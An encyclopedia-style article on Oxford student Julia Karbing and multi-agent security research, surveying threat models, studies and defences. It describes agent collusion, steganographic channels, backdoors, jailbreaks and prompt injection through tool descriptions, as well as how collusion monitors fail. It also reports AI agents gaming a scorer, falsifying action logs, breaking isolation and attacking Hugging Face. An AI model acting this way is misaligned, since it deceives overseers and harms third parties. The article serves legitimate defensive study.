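# Julia Karbing and multi-agent security research at Oxford

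## What is known of Karbing's research, and the field it belongs to

Julia Karbing is a graduate student in machine learning at the University of Oxford. She has said she studies multi-agent security, which covers threats that arise or grow because AI agents interact, and defences against them. An AI agent is an AI system that acts with some autonomy to pursue a goal, for example by using tools or sending messages. The field got its name in 2023. Christian Schroeder de Witt, one of its leading advocates, was supervising Karbing when she described her work in January 2025.

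Karbing introduced herself in three sentences in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*, of 15 January 2025. She was a first-year PhD student under Philip Torr and Schroeder de Witt, focusing on multi-agent security and deception. She was also interested more broadly in AI safety and cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems can work with one another and with people for common benefit. She came to machine learning from economics and philosophy, and was interested in where her research might overlap with them. She did not mention any project, method or result.

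The foundation funds research on cooperation among AI systems. It chose Karbing and 15 others from 177 applications, based on the potential impact of their proposals, their academic records and their interest in multi-agent problems. This is the only known outside recognition of her work.

In early December 2026, the Torr Vision Group, Torr's laboratory, still listed Karbing among its 21 graduate students. The list gives no research topics, so it is unclear whether she has kept to the focus she announced in her first year. Searches of the web and the preprint server arXiv on 4 December 2026 found no paper or talk under her name. They could easily have missed a paper, because such searches match names poorly and these did not cover Google Scholar, OpenReview (a site where many machine learning conferences run their peer review) or her supervisors' publication lists.

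Karbing's own research should not be inferred from her supervisors' papers. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025), a long survey by one of them, sets out the field's definitions and threats and is a good guide to the field she chose. But it is not evidence of her work, since Schroeder de Witt was its only author in May 2025 and Karbing was not among the 24 authors it had by April 2026.

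### The two Oxford groups

Her supervisors lead separate but overlapping groups in Oxford's Department of Engineering Science. Torr leads the older one, the Torr Vision Group, which began at Oxford Brookes University in 2005, moved to the University of Oxford in 2013 and made its reputation in computer vision. Its current application areas are AI for science and AI safety. Part of the safety work deals with harmful text, convincing fakes and other problematic output from large generative models. Another part deals with AI agents, alone or in groups, that control an operating system or use websites. The researchers are trying to extend safety methods developed for generative models to these agents.

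Schroeder de Witt did his doctorate in that group and remains a collaborating principal investigator there. He also heads the Oxford Witt Lab. According to the University of Oxford's *Christian Schroeder de Witt* profile, the lab works towards "technical assurance", meaning auditable evidence that an AI system will stay within stated safety and security bounds by design, under test and in operation. Much of its research deals with threats that are undetectable in theory or in practice. These include steganography (hiding a message inside innocent-looking content), illusory attacks (tampering with what an agent observes in a way the agent cannot detect) and backdoors (dormant behaviour that a particular input sets off). If such threats are feasible, an overseer who relies on noticing suspicious behaviour may never detect them. The lab therefore argues for building security into a system from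 the start.

Deception, the other half of Karbing's stated focus, is close to the centre of this programme. In *Multi-Agent Security*, a talk at Wolfson College, Oxford, on 31 January, Schroeder de Witt (2024) argued that security underlies trust, and that without it cooperation is risky for weak parties, inefficient for strong ones and difficult between equals. Because stealth and deception are always possible, the perception of insecurity alone can turn cooperation into conflict. In international relations, a security dilemma arises when one state's precautions look to its neighbours like preparations for attack. Schroeder de Witt expects AI agents to bring the same dynamic to the digital world.

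This is an argument by analogy, from people and nations to software. Only experiments can settle whether AI agents distrust and deceive each other as states do. One step in that direction would be the framework promised in the abstract in the University of Oxford's *Multi-Agent Security* listing, for evaluating when agents may decide to collude maliciously. The analogy at least explains how interests in cooperation and deception can belong to one line of research, as they did in Karbing's statement.

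### What counts as a multi-agent system

Schroeder de Witt defines a multi-agent system as a network of two or more autonomous AI agents that make their own decisions and affect one another, either by communicating directly or by changing a shared environment. The agents may hold private information. They typically have varying degrees of autonomy, pursue their own goals or goals delegated by a person or another AI system, and adapt to what the others do.

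The hedges leave independent decisions and mutual influence as the only firm requirements. A team of agents that one company built for a single job therefore qualifies, as does an open marketplace of agents with rival owners, whose interests partly align and partly conflict. Agents that never exchange messages can also qualify. For example, two trading agents that react to each other's effect on a price form a multi-agent system, and an overseer who monitored only messages would miss their interaction.

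Older distributed software also consists of many interacting parts. According to Schroeder de Witt, AI agents differ in that they can reason flexibly and often communicate in free-form language. Conventional programs communicate through an application programming interface, a fixed set of permitted requests and replies, so an engineer can check each message against that set. Nobody can list every harmless English sentence, and a sentence that looks harmless can carry a second meaning for a reader who knows where to look. Schroeder de Witt doesn't propose simply forbidding free-form communication, because he thinks agents need it to generalise across tasks.

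### Threat models, and the scope of the field

Security researchers start with a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what the attacker can do and what needs protection. In the 2026 version of the survey, Schroeder de Witt and 23 co-authors tie what needs protection to three classic goals: confidentiality (only authorised parties can see the information), integrity (nobody can alter it undetected) and availability (legitimate users can reach it when they need it).

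An illustration in the survey shows a threat model in which the attackers are agents. Two AI agents, Mallory and Trudy, share a message board with a human user, Bob. Both contain undetectable backdoors and use steganography to coordinate a deception of Bob, while an overseer watching the board finds their posts unremarkable. The attackers already have a legitimate place in the system and coordinate through a channel hidden in permitted messages, and the aim of defence is to protect Bob's ability to act on accurate information. Small changes to the threat model alter the problem considerably. If only one agent were malicious, it would have no accomplice to receive hidden messages, and the problem would be an ordinary case of one agent lying to one person.

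Schroeder de Witt's definition of multi-agent security covers threats that "emerge or are amplified" through interaction between agents, along with technical defences, detection methods and governance. It also includes the design of protocols and environments in which agents can cooperate safely, the trade-offs between security, performance and coordination, and how systems of agents interact with human users and institutions.

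"Emerge" and "amplified" describe different things. Collusion emerges, since it takes at least two agents. A jailbreak, an input that gets a model to ignore its safety training, works against a single model, and interaction amplifies it when the compromised agent passes it to others. Including amplified threats makes it hard to say where the field stops, because most weaknesses of a single model get worse when the model is connected to something. The 2026 version, for example, spends several pages on dangers between one chatbot and one person, such as manipulative design and the extraction of private training data, on the grounds that these weaknesses compound when every agent is a separate point of attack. That is a reasonable warning to engineers but a loose boundary for a new discipline. The threats that need more than one agent make a stronger case for the field.

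### How it differs from securing a model or a network

Most work on AI security deals with one model at a time. Researchers test whether an attacker can jailbreak it, corrupt its training data, fool it with a doctored image or plant instructions in a web page it will read (prompt injection). Schroeder de Witt argues that agents that pass all these tests individually can still form an unsafe system, a property known as non-compositionality. For example, several agents might each carry out a step that looks innocuous, while the steps together amount to an attack. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which chose Karbing as a fellow, has the same concern. In its call for proposals, *Multi-Agent Security*, it asks for work on vulnerabilities that single-agent systems do not have, and on how combinations of AI systems can get past safeguards that hold for each system alone.

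Conventional network security already deals with many machines and many users, so multi-agent security has to be distinguished from it on other grounds. Its basic tools are encryption, authentication (checking who a party is) and access control (deciding what that party may do), under the rule that everyone gets only the access their task requires. These tools still have uses when the users are AI agents. But encryption protects a message from outsiders, and in the case of Mallory and Trudy the danger is at both ends of the channel, so encrypting it would only make the overseer's job harder.

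Identity is the other weak point. Schroeder de Witt and his co-authors observe in the 2026 version that access controls assume fairly stable identities, but agents may exist only briefly and hand tasks to other agents. They write that most current deployments let agents borrow the credentials of a human user or an existing service. The log then shows that the user's account deleted a file, but not which of five agents in a chain of delegation did it. Audits depend on attribution (establishing which agent caused a harm and which person or organisation was behind it), which can become impossible in such a chain.

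Computer scientists have worried about treacherous insiders for decades, as Schroeder de Witt acknowledges. Research on Byzantine fault tolerance, which goes back to Leslie Lamport and colleagues in 1982, aims to keep a distributed system working when some of its components fail or send false information. Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a joint result without revealing their inputs to one another. Hospitals could use it to work out an average recovery time without sharing patient records. Schroeder de Witt argues that nobody knows how much such guarantees would reduce performance when the participants are autonomous agents conversing in natural language. He adds that some of the techniques, such as zero-knowledge proofs, which prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else, do not yet scale to the largest models.

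Game theorists have an even more direct claim to priority. In a security game, a defender with limited resources chooses a randomised plan *x*, such as a probability for each patrol route. The attacker observes the plan and picks the reply *b(x)* with the best payoff for the attacker. Knowing this, the defender chooses *x* to maximise *U(x, b(x))*, the defender's payoff after the attacker replies. James Pita and colleagues reported in 2008 that Los Angeles International Airport had put a system of this type, ARMOR, into use. The classical version assumes perfectly rational players. Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass later relaxed that assumption by reducing players' payoffs according to the computation they use, so that a strategy is stable if no player would gain from switching to another algorithm after this reduction.

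Even so, security games only partly fit present AI agents. A security game needs a defined set of moves and payoffs, and theorists mostly study equilibria, states in which no player would gain by changing only its own strategy. Schroeder de Witt points out that pre-trained agents may behave in ways far from any equilibrium.

A large body of work also studies groups of AI agents as defenders. In the fourth Cyber Autonomy Gym (CAGE) Challenge, a simulated exercise in network defence, each agent protected its own zone of a computer network and had to coordinate with the others to protect the whole. The survey reviews this work as background. This work is also relevant to multi-agent security because a team of defending agents is itself a multi-agent system that an attacker can try to subvert.

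### Where the name comes from

Schroeder de Witt traces the term "multi-agent security" to a workshop on the subject at NeurIPS 2023, one of the main machine learning conferences. The workshop's organisers predicted that security would become key to AI safety. He gave his Wolfson College talk within weeks of the workshop. The Cooperative AI Foundation gave an early overview of the field in a 2025 report on multi-agent risks. The first version of *Open Challenges* appeared that May and describes multi-agent security in its abstract as "a new field".

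Credit for founding multi-agent security is hard to assign. Christian Schroeder de Witt's university profile calls it a field he "recently defined", and Schmidt Sciences' *Christian Schroeder de Witt* also says that his work has defined it. Neither source is independent, since the first is his own department's page and the second comes from a body that funds him. It seems fair to say that he explicitly defined a subject whose parts already existed in cryptography, game theory and machine learning. Karbing named it as her focus in January 2025, when the label was a little over a year old and four months before *Open Challenges* appeared.

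## How interaction between agents creates new threats

### Why safe parts can make an unsafe whole

In the 2026 version of *Open Challenges*, Schroeder de Witt and his co-authors trace non-compositionality, the way individually safe agents can form an unsafe system, to four sources. The first is information asymmetry. An agent that fills in a single web form cannot tell that the form is part of a fraud if only the agent that planned the job has seen the whole request. The second is network effects, in which connections between agents multiply a small local failure. The third is emergent agency, in which a group pursues goals or has abilities that no member had alone. The fourth is that interaction can produce behavior the agents were never trained to show. In hidden-role games, where players do not know who is on their side, Aitchison and colleagues reported in 2021 that agents learned to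 manipulate their teammates' beliefs and betray them without explicit training in deception.

The remaining source is shared state, such as a common memory or message board. Agents need it to coordinate, but one agent can put something false or harmful where all the others will read it. Giving every agent the full record reduces information asymmetry but also gives an attacker more to corrupt.

### How a small difference in one agent changes the whole network

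Network effects are the easiest of these sources to quantify. As a hypothetical example, suppose each compromised agent contacts 4 others and passes on a harmful instruction with probability *p* each time. On average, it compromises 4*p* new agents.

At *p* = 0.2, each infected agent infects an average of 0.8 others. Those infect 0.64 more, and so on, so the spread reaches an average of 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 agents, including the first, before it dies out. At *p* = 0.3 the average is 1.2, so each round is typically a fifth larger than the one before, and the spread can keep growing. The probability *q* that it still dies out by chance solves *q* = (0.7 + 0.3*q*)⁴, which gives about 60%, mostly from cases where the first few agents infect nobody.

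If each agent has 4 contacts and passes a problem to each with probability *p*, the threshold for sustained spread is *p* = 0.25, where an affected agent passes it to one other on average. A test of a single agent would show only a modest difference between *p* = 0.2 and *p* = 0.3, but a network would contain the problem at 0.2 and might not at 0.3. Topology, meaning which agents can communicate with which, matters as much. With 3 contacts instead of 4, even *p* = 0.3 gives an average of 0.9, and the spread dies out.

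The arithmetic assumes a large network, independent transmissions and no agent contacted twice. Independence is the most doubtful assumption, since copies of one model will often all accept or all refuse the same instruction. The instruction would then tend to spread to nearly all agents or very few, rather than to a number close to the average.

### Who the attacker is

Conventional threat models describe an attacker by identity, intent, motivation, capability and opportunity. Schroeder de Witt and his co-authors keep these attributes and add several more for systems of agents, of which the source of intent is probably the most important. A person may direct the harm, or it may come from what the agents learned in training, for example from a badly specified reward. In mixed cases, a person sets a general goal and the agents choose harmful means. The damage can look the same in every case,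 but the remedy differs, since locking out a malicious user does not correct a reward that encourages misbehaviour.

Other additions describe the attacker's reach: how much the agents do without human control, where the attacker sits in the network, how far its influence spreads from there, and whether it can set the agents' goals or alter their shared memory. A compromised agent that assigns work to fifty others, for example, is more dangerous than the same agent at the end of a chain.

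Security engineers usually assume the worst case, in which a single adversary controls all compromised machines. The co-authors extend this assumption to agents and add that the adversary can grow, because colluding agents may compromise others or induce them to join. The attacker is then a coalition with changing membership, which makes attribution harder because no single agent has to appear responsible.

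### The classes of threat

The co-authors sort the threats into ten classes. They say the list is not exhaustive and that they put simplicity ahead of strict theory. The classes overlap, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

Heterogeneous attacks have some of the clearest experimental support. In these attacks, the attacker divides a job between a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker model that does not. Jones and colleagues reported in 2024 that Claude 3 Opus and a jailbroken Llama 2 70B together generated vulnerable code 43% of the time, while either model alone did so less than 3% of the time. This is not quite a pure case of non-compositionality, because the weaker model was harmless on its own only because it lacked the skill.

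Secret collusion is coordination that agents hide from their overseers. In 2024, Motwani and colleagues found that language models could collude secretly while equally capable overseers monitored them.

In a swarm attack, many agents pool their efforts. Each might have restricted access and collect one harmless-looking fragment of information, but together the fragments reveal what the restrictions were meant to protect. In a cascade attack, a local failure spreads through the system. Gu and colleagues showed in 2024 that a single doctored image could infect up to a million agents. The co-authors also cite the crash of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. High-frequency trading algorithms contributed to the crash, although later studies concluded that they did not cause it. These algorithms were not AI agents, so the crash is only a precedent for the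 danger.

Two classes of threat arise when agents' interests diverge. In the first, exploitation, agents take advantage of others, for instance by free-riding on their work. Lu and colleagues trained an agent to influence how its opponents learn. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying a cooperative partner, the agent first encouraged a simple learner to cooperate and then exploited it. The second class, conflict, covers escalation and the ruin of shared resources. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues put language models in charge of eight simulated nations. All five models they tested escalated in some form, even though peaceful options were available.

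When the co-authors discuss privacy failures and attacks on overseers, they mostly describe how these could happen. An agent with access to medical records might reveal a diagnosis in a summary it writes for an agent without access, even with no attacker involved. An agent might also compromise the agent appointed to check it.

The last two classes of threat extend beyond software. In one, a hijacked robot could feed false sensor readings into a map that its whole fleet uses. The other, sociotechnical threats, affects people and institutions, sometimes by accident. In a small experiment from the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 report on multi-agent risks, GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles. The model could answer about 96% of factual questions from the original texts, but under 60% after eight rewrites.

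Attacks in any class also vary in how easily a defender can detect them, how long they take and whether the harm is reversible. The owner of a leaked password, for example, can cancel it but cannot undo the leak. Schroeder de Witt and his co-authors warn that these difficulties compound, so an attack that is stealthy, slow and irreversible is much harder to stop than an attack with only one of these features.

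### Testing the effect of architecture

*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, measured whether rearranging agents changes how easily a malicious user can misuse them. In its threat model, the user makes harmful requests in ordinary language and cannot alter the models or the code. The paper's four authors include Schroeder de Witt but not Karbing.

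The team rebuilt three single-agent misuse benchmarks: BrowserART for web browsing (100 harmful tasks), RedCode-Gen for writing code (160) and OS-Harm for operating a desktop computer (44). They kept the tasks fixed and compared a lone agent with 12 multi-agent arrangements, which varied the agents' roles, what they could remember and how they were connected. In a star topology, a central orchestrator plans the work and instructs the other agents. In a chain, agents work in a fixed order, and in a mesh they communicate directly with no agent in charge.

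Each attempt at a harmful task ended in one of four ways: the system refused while planning, refused during execution, took some harmful action without finishing, or completed the task. The team separately measured success on ordinary tasks. Their main model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024 and has since superseded. The table gives the percentage of harmful tasks it completed in six of the arrangements.

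| Arrangement | BrowserART | RedCode-Gen | OS-Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone agent | 10.0 | 9.4 | 4.5 |
| Orchestrator with one executor | 5.0 | 14.4 | 2.3 |
| Star, two specialists | 38.0 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Star, four specialists | 31.0 | 17.5 | 9.1 |
| Chain, four specialists | 16.0 | 42.5 | 15.9 |
| Mesh, four specialists | 7.0 | 20.6 | 13.6 |

Across all three benchmarks, 27 of GPT-4o's 36 multi-agent results were worse than a single agent's. The biggest increase was on RedCode-Gen, where a chain of agents completed 42.5% of harmful tasks, compared with 9.4% for one agent. On BrowserART, using two specialist agents raised the share from 10% to 38%. Success on ordinary tasks also rose slightly, from 92.9% to 95.2%, so a developer who measured only ordinary performance would have counted the change as an improvement.

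The star topology was the least safe of the three on BrowserART but the safest on the other two benchmarks. Memory had smaller effects than topology. Giving every agent the complete record lowered harmful completion in only one of six combinations of topology and benchmark, so it is not a reliable fix for information asymmetry.

Hagag and colleagues partly blame that asymmetry, since specialists receive narrow instructions and cannot see the harmful purpose. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because the orchestrator also refused less often when it had specialists, despite always seeing the full request. On BrowserART, it refused 94% of harmful tasks at the planning stage with one executor, but only 40% with two specialists. The researchers suggest that orchestrators divide up a task without judging whether it is safe, which leaves no agent responsible for the whole. This is plausible,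 but they did not test it separately.

The results depend heavily on the model. With two specialists on BrowserART, Qwen3-VL went from 9% to 40% and Llama 70B from 27% to 42%, while GPT-5.4 never exceeded 3% on that benchmark and Claude Sonnet 4 never exceeded 7%. Better safety training may remove much of the danger from this kind of misuse, although even strong models did worse on OS-Harm when an orchestrator simply delegated the work. The team tested all six models on BrowserART, but only three on OS-Harm and two on RedCode-Gen. The two on RedCode-Gen were GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.4 completed no harmful tasks there, so the study's biggest effect appeared only in GPT-4o.

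Language models scored the attempts, and after an initial round of corrections the researchers found discrepancies in 7% of the logs they spot-checked. They fixed those, but the unchecked logs probably contain similar errors. Such errors are unlikely to explain a jump from 10% to 38%, but they could explain the OS-Harm increase from 4.5% to 9.1%, which amounts to two extra tasks. The study also left out prompt injection, malicious agents inside the system and dedicated safety monitors, so it provides no evidence about collusion or cascades.

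### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated for six days at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

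The incident fits the extended attacker model well. METR found no sign that a person had directed the attack. Most of the agents it examined were trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could pass without solving their tasks properly. The attacker was also a growing coalition. Of 533 agents already established on the board, over 90% joined, many within hours of another agent's breakthrough. Coordinators assigned work, other agents specialised, and some risked failing their own tests to gather information for the group, though one agent refused to take part.

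This is strong evidence for swarm attacks and for the danger of shared state. It also somewhat supports emergent agency, since METR judged that the group reached milestones that even long-running agents probably could not have reached alone. But the investigators did not run the same agents without the board, so nobody knows how much the collaboration added. Interaction clearly amplified the misconduct, but this is not a clean case of non-compositionality because the agents were not safe to begin with. Many were already looking for ways to cheat, often because their assigned task was impossible.

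Attacks on oversight appeared in an early form. At least 20% of the agents in METR's data showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, all apparently small trials meant to deceive the scorer. Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) adds in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

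The attack spread much like a cascade, but the agents read about it and chose to help, which is closer to recruitment than infection. A board also reaches every reader at once, whereas each agent in the illustration above has 4 contacts.

The incident does not test secret collusion through messages disguised as innocent ones. The board was unauthorised, but investigators could read its entries afterwards. The incident provides little evidence about heterogeneous attacks, since about 95% of the agents were copies of one internal model and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. It also does not test exploitation or conflict between rival owners, since the agents had largely compatible aims and METR noticed no free-riding. It involved no physical attacks or manipulation of the public.

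OpenAI limited METR's investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and could redact non-public information from the report, although METR states that the report notes every redaction important to its conclusions. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that its analysis was misleading. The report's headline numbers are more reliable than its detailed claims about motive.

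The incident at OpenAI also makes GPT-5.4's results in the architecture study less reassuring. Those results concern refusals of a malicious user's requests, but the OpenAI incident involved no malicious user, and the agents came up with their own reasons to attack.

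## Defences and the problems still unsolved

Schroeder de Witt and his co-authors look for defences against these threats in the whole system as well as in each agent. They group the open problems into six areas: environment design, provenance, protocols, monitoring, containment and attribution.

### Restricting what agents can do

Environment design means choosing what each agent can see, do and be rewarded for, to limit the damage even an undetected attacker can do. One example in the survey is CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. One language model plans the work from the user's request alone. A second model reads untrusted material, such as web pages, but cannot use tools. A separate program tracks where each piece of data came from and checks the security rules before any tool runs. CaMeL blocked nearly all the injections in a standard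 test and performed comparably on ordinary tasks.

CaMeL protects a single assistant, but permissions set separately for each agent can together allow a leak, such as when one agent can read a confidential file and another can send email. CaMeL also has trouble when the next step depends on what an agent finds during the task. Progress would mean proving a limit on the harm that compromised agents could do together, while keeping the system useful.

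*Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) partly achieves this for systems in which an orchestrator revises its plan during a task. An agent that fails at its task picks a reason from a fixed list, and none of its other text reaches the planner. The planner repairs the plan using a fixed set of operations, and the system checks the result against the user's permissions. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Kaer blocked 92.3% of attacks. ControlValve, the best earlier defence, blocked 69.8%, and the undefended system Magentic-One blocked 35.0%. Kaer also completed more ordinary tasks than ControlValve (64.3% against 54.3%).

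Kaer assumes an honest orchestrator. It also prevents agents from contacting each other directly, which rules out much of the free-form communication that Schroeder de Witt thinks they need. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used false outputs that the basic system did not verify.

### Tracking data and securing messages

Provenance is a record of where information came from and what has happened to it since. A digital signature can show who sent a message and that nobody altered it, but not that the message is true. Checking what each agent receives isn't enough either, because agents summarise and merge their sources. For example, a lie on a web page may reach an agent further down the chain as part of another agent's confident summary.

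Schroeder de Witt and his co-authors want each item to carry information about its source, so that later agents can judge how far to trust it. Security engineers already use audit logs to build provenance graphs, which show how events on a computer led to one another. These graphs can need huge amounts of storage even for one machine, and Schroeder de Witt and his colleagues say that nobody has proposed a way to use them to detect attacks in multi-agent systems. A good test of such a method would be whether it could trace a planted falsehood to its source after several agents had rewritten it, without needing more storage than operators could afford.

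The co-authors discuss communication protocols as part of the same problem. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects agents to tools. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in 2025, connects agents to each other. An attacker can hide instructions in the description of an MCP tool, or replace the tool once agents trust it. The "agent cards" that A2A agents use to describe themselves can also carry hidden instructions. Hardening one agent leaves the others exposed, since a single poisoned server can compromise every agent that connects to it.

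Cryptography offers some remedies. With a commitment scheme, for example, an agent can lock in a plan without revealing it, and others can later check that the plan has not changed. It is unclear how to apply such schemes to open-ended conversation.

A simpler idea is to paraphrase every message to scramble any hidden signal. Researchers tried this on ChatDev, a team of software-writing agents. Without paraphrasing, 15 of 50 attempts to build a simple program succeeded. With paraphrasing, only 4 did, or 3 when the paraphraser took context into account, and some hidden channels survived. A successful protocol would have to cut hidden communication substantially while harming the agents' performance much less.

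### Monitoring, and detecting collusion from the inside

A monitor has to detect harm that no single message reveals. Abdelnabi and colleagues put three filters around a travel-planning assistant to check incoming messages, personal data and proposed actions. Leaks of private data fell from 70% to under 2%. But filters like these check only visible content, so they can miss steganography. A monitor that watches each agent separately can also miss collusion when the evidence about each agent is weak and is suspicious only in combination.

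In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) looked inside the models instead. The paper's six authors include both of Karbing's supervisors but not Karbing herself. The team used committee discussions covering 50 scenarios to train probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations (the internal numbers it computes while processing text). A summary of the study, *Detecting Collusion Through Multi Agent Interpretability*, describes groups of four agents, two of which sometimes had secret instructions to collude.

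The probes give each agent a suspicion score, and the monitor has to combine the scores when the colluding group is unknown. Among *n* agents there are 2ⁿ − *n* − 1 possible groups of two or more, which is 11 groups for four agents and 1,013 for ten. For each group *G*, the monitor can compute the ratio *p*_G(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*), where *p*_G(*x*) is the probability of the observed scores *x* if *G* is colluding and *p*₀(*x*) is their probability if nobody is. One approach raises an alarm if the largest ratio passes a threshold, and another averages the ratios. The better choice depends on how many agents collude and how strongly the collusion shows in each one's activations, and no known test is best in every case.

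The researchers then applied the probes, without retraining, to blackjack games in which colluding players shared a card count through public signals. On each of four open-weight models, the best method reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen collusive game gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one, so random guessing would score 0.5. Claude Sonnet, given the transcripts and a few examples from the probes' training data, caught only 11 of 20 collusive games. This comparison somewhat overstates the probes' advantage, because no method was best across all models and tasks, and a real monitor would have to pick one in advance.

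Detection was weaker when nobody had told the agents to collude. In one environment built by other researchers, the agents mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes, so someone reading the transcripts would have missed nearly all of them. The probes transferred only partially to such environments. They may have been detecting the instruction to collude as much as collusion itself.

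*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) points to a further weakness. Rerunning the original code on one model reproduced the perfect score on committee discussions, but on the benchmark's more varied tasks, which include sabotaged code reviews, the best method for each model scored only 0.79 to 0.85. With false alarms limited to 1% of honest runs, these methods caught an estimated 17–23% of collusive ones. That estimate is shaky because each set had at most 36 honest runs, so a single false alarm would mean a rate of at least 2.8%.

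If one run in 1,000 is collusive, a monitor that catches 20% of collusive runs and flags 1% of honest ones would raise about 50 false alarms for every real case it found. The method also needs access to every agent's activations, which rival companies are unlikely to share. A detector with a threshold fixed in advance would be real progress if it caught uninstructed collusion in unfamiliar settings and raised few enough false alarms for people to investigate.

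### Containment and the security tax

Engineers can limit how far a compromised agent's influence spreads by dividing the network, running agents in sandboxes, authenticating every request and installing kill switches. Protecting agents individually is not enough, because an attacker can still use a properly authenticated message to persuade an agent to do something harmful. A convincing defence would set a known limit on how many agents an attacker could reach and leave useful cooperation largely intact.

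The second requirement creates the security-utility trade-off, the loss of useful work or cooperation that a defence causes. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues measured this loss in *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (2025), using a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. While the agents were working on porous materials, the attacker told one of them to mix chemicals that would explode. The attacker chose that agent at random from the five that remained after excluding the manager, Atlas, and the robot engineer, Deng.

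In one undefended run, the compromised agent, Faraday, told Curie that an urgent customer order required the mixture. Curie passed this on to Atlas, Atlas told Deng to prepare the robot, and Deng ran the code that caused the explosion. The agents reworded the instruction as they passed it along, so a filter searching for the attacker's exact words could have missed it.

The researchers compared two types of defence. They gave every agent either safety instructions to beware of suspicious messages or a "vaccine", a false memory of safely handling an unrelated malicious request, such as one to send the laboratory's microscope to a stranger's address. In the passive version of each, agents only resisted the malicious message, while in the active version they also tried to stop it spreading. A separate experiment measured cooperation by whether agents accepted unusual but harmless requests.

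| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

Each security figure averages 180 runs, 36 on each of five OpenAI models. Active vaccines allowed 18 explosions and active instructions 22, which is too small a difference to rank them. The difference in cooperation is much clearer. Active instructions cut one version of GPT-4o's acceptance of harmless requests from 91.7% to 16.7%, while vaccines had almost no effect on it. Instructions also made GPT-3.5 less secure, with active ones lowering its share of runs without an explosion from 86.1% to 66.7%.

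The tax in this experiment therefore came from the instructions, and security did not always carry one. But accepting an odd request is a poor measure of teamwork, and the researchers acknowledge that it may not reflect how well a team performs. They also tested only simple attacks, in one laboratory, on models from 2024 or earlier.

Later researchers have sometimes overstated the finding. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the security tax as an observed loss of efficiency and task performance from stronger controls and monitoring, but Peigné and colleagues measured neither. The ChatDev test is better evidence of lost performance because it counted working programs.

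Other defences appear to reduce usefulness less. Wang, Chen and Gong (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, studied systems in which several agents answer the same question and a manager combines their answers. Their attacks succeeded up to 100% of the time against existing rules for combining answers. Their own rule, SecMAS, picks the answer closest in meaning to a sufficiently large subset of the others. It withstood every attack they tried and was about as useful as existing rules when there was no attack.

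SecMAS relies on most agents in each group being honest. That is a reasonable assumption if an attacker has broken into one of several agents, but it would have failed in the Hugging Face incident, where most of the agents joined in. Copies of one model may also give the same wrong answer without any attacker.

### Attribution and governance

Attribution has to work even when some agents falsify the evidence. Separate logs can show what each agent did without showing which actions affected the outcome. One possible tool is the Shapley value, which averages how much an agent adds to the outcome over every order in which the agents could have joined. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, where two models together succeeded 43% of the time, suppose that each alone had succeeded 3% of the time. Each would then add 3 percentage points when it came first and 40 when it came second, for a Shapley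 value of 21.5. Because the calculation measures contribution rather than guilt, it gives equal shares to the jailbroken model and the one given seemingly harmless work.

Schroeder de Witt and his co-authors warn that such methods assume agents take part honestly. They suggest combining causal analysis with signed records and traceable identities for agents. A successful method would identify the right agents even when some are forging evidence, and distinguish attacks from accidents such as faulty software.

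The co-authors' governance framework has three layers: institutions, protocols and controls that operate while agents run. On institutions, they say that the EU AI Act does not mention multi-agent risks and that Singapore's January 2026 framework is the only one to acknowledge them. The protocols MCP and A2A lack both enforceable limits on agents' actions and records good enough for an audit. On controls, the co-authors cite a simulated market in which Syrnikov and colleagues found that telling agents not to collude had no measurable effect, but that collusion fell when a controller enforced published rules with penalties. Companies may underinvest in such controls, since each would pay the full cost of its own while everyone shared the benefit. The framework is more useful for identifying what each layer lacks than for working out how to fix it.

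### Whether the field is new

Schroeder de Witt and his co-authors want to anticipate threats that multi-agent systems make possible but that few people have yet seen in practice. Sceptics can object that distributed-systems security and existing threat lists, such as Ken Huang's MAESTRO framework, already cover these threats. MAESTRO sorts the threats to deployed multi-agent systems, and the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, has used it in a guide to multi-agent threats. Schroeder de Witt and his co-authors reply that earlier work on securing multi-agent systems mainly dealt with structured protocols, and that MAESTRO catalogues known threats.

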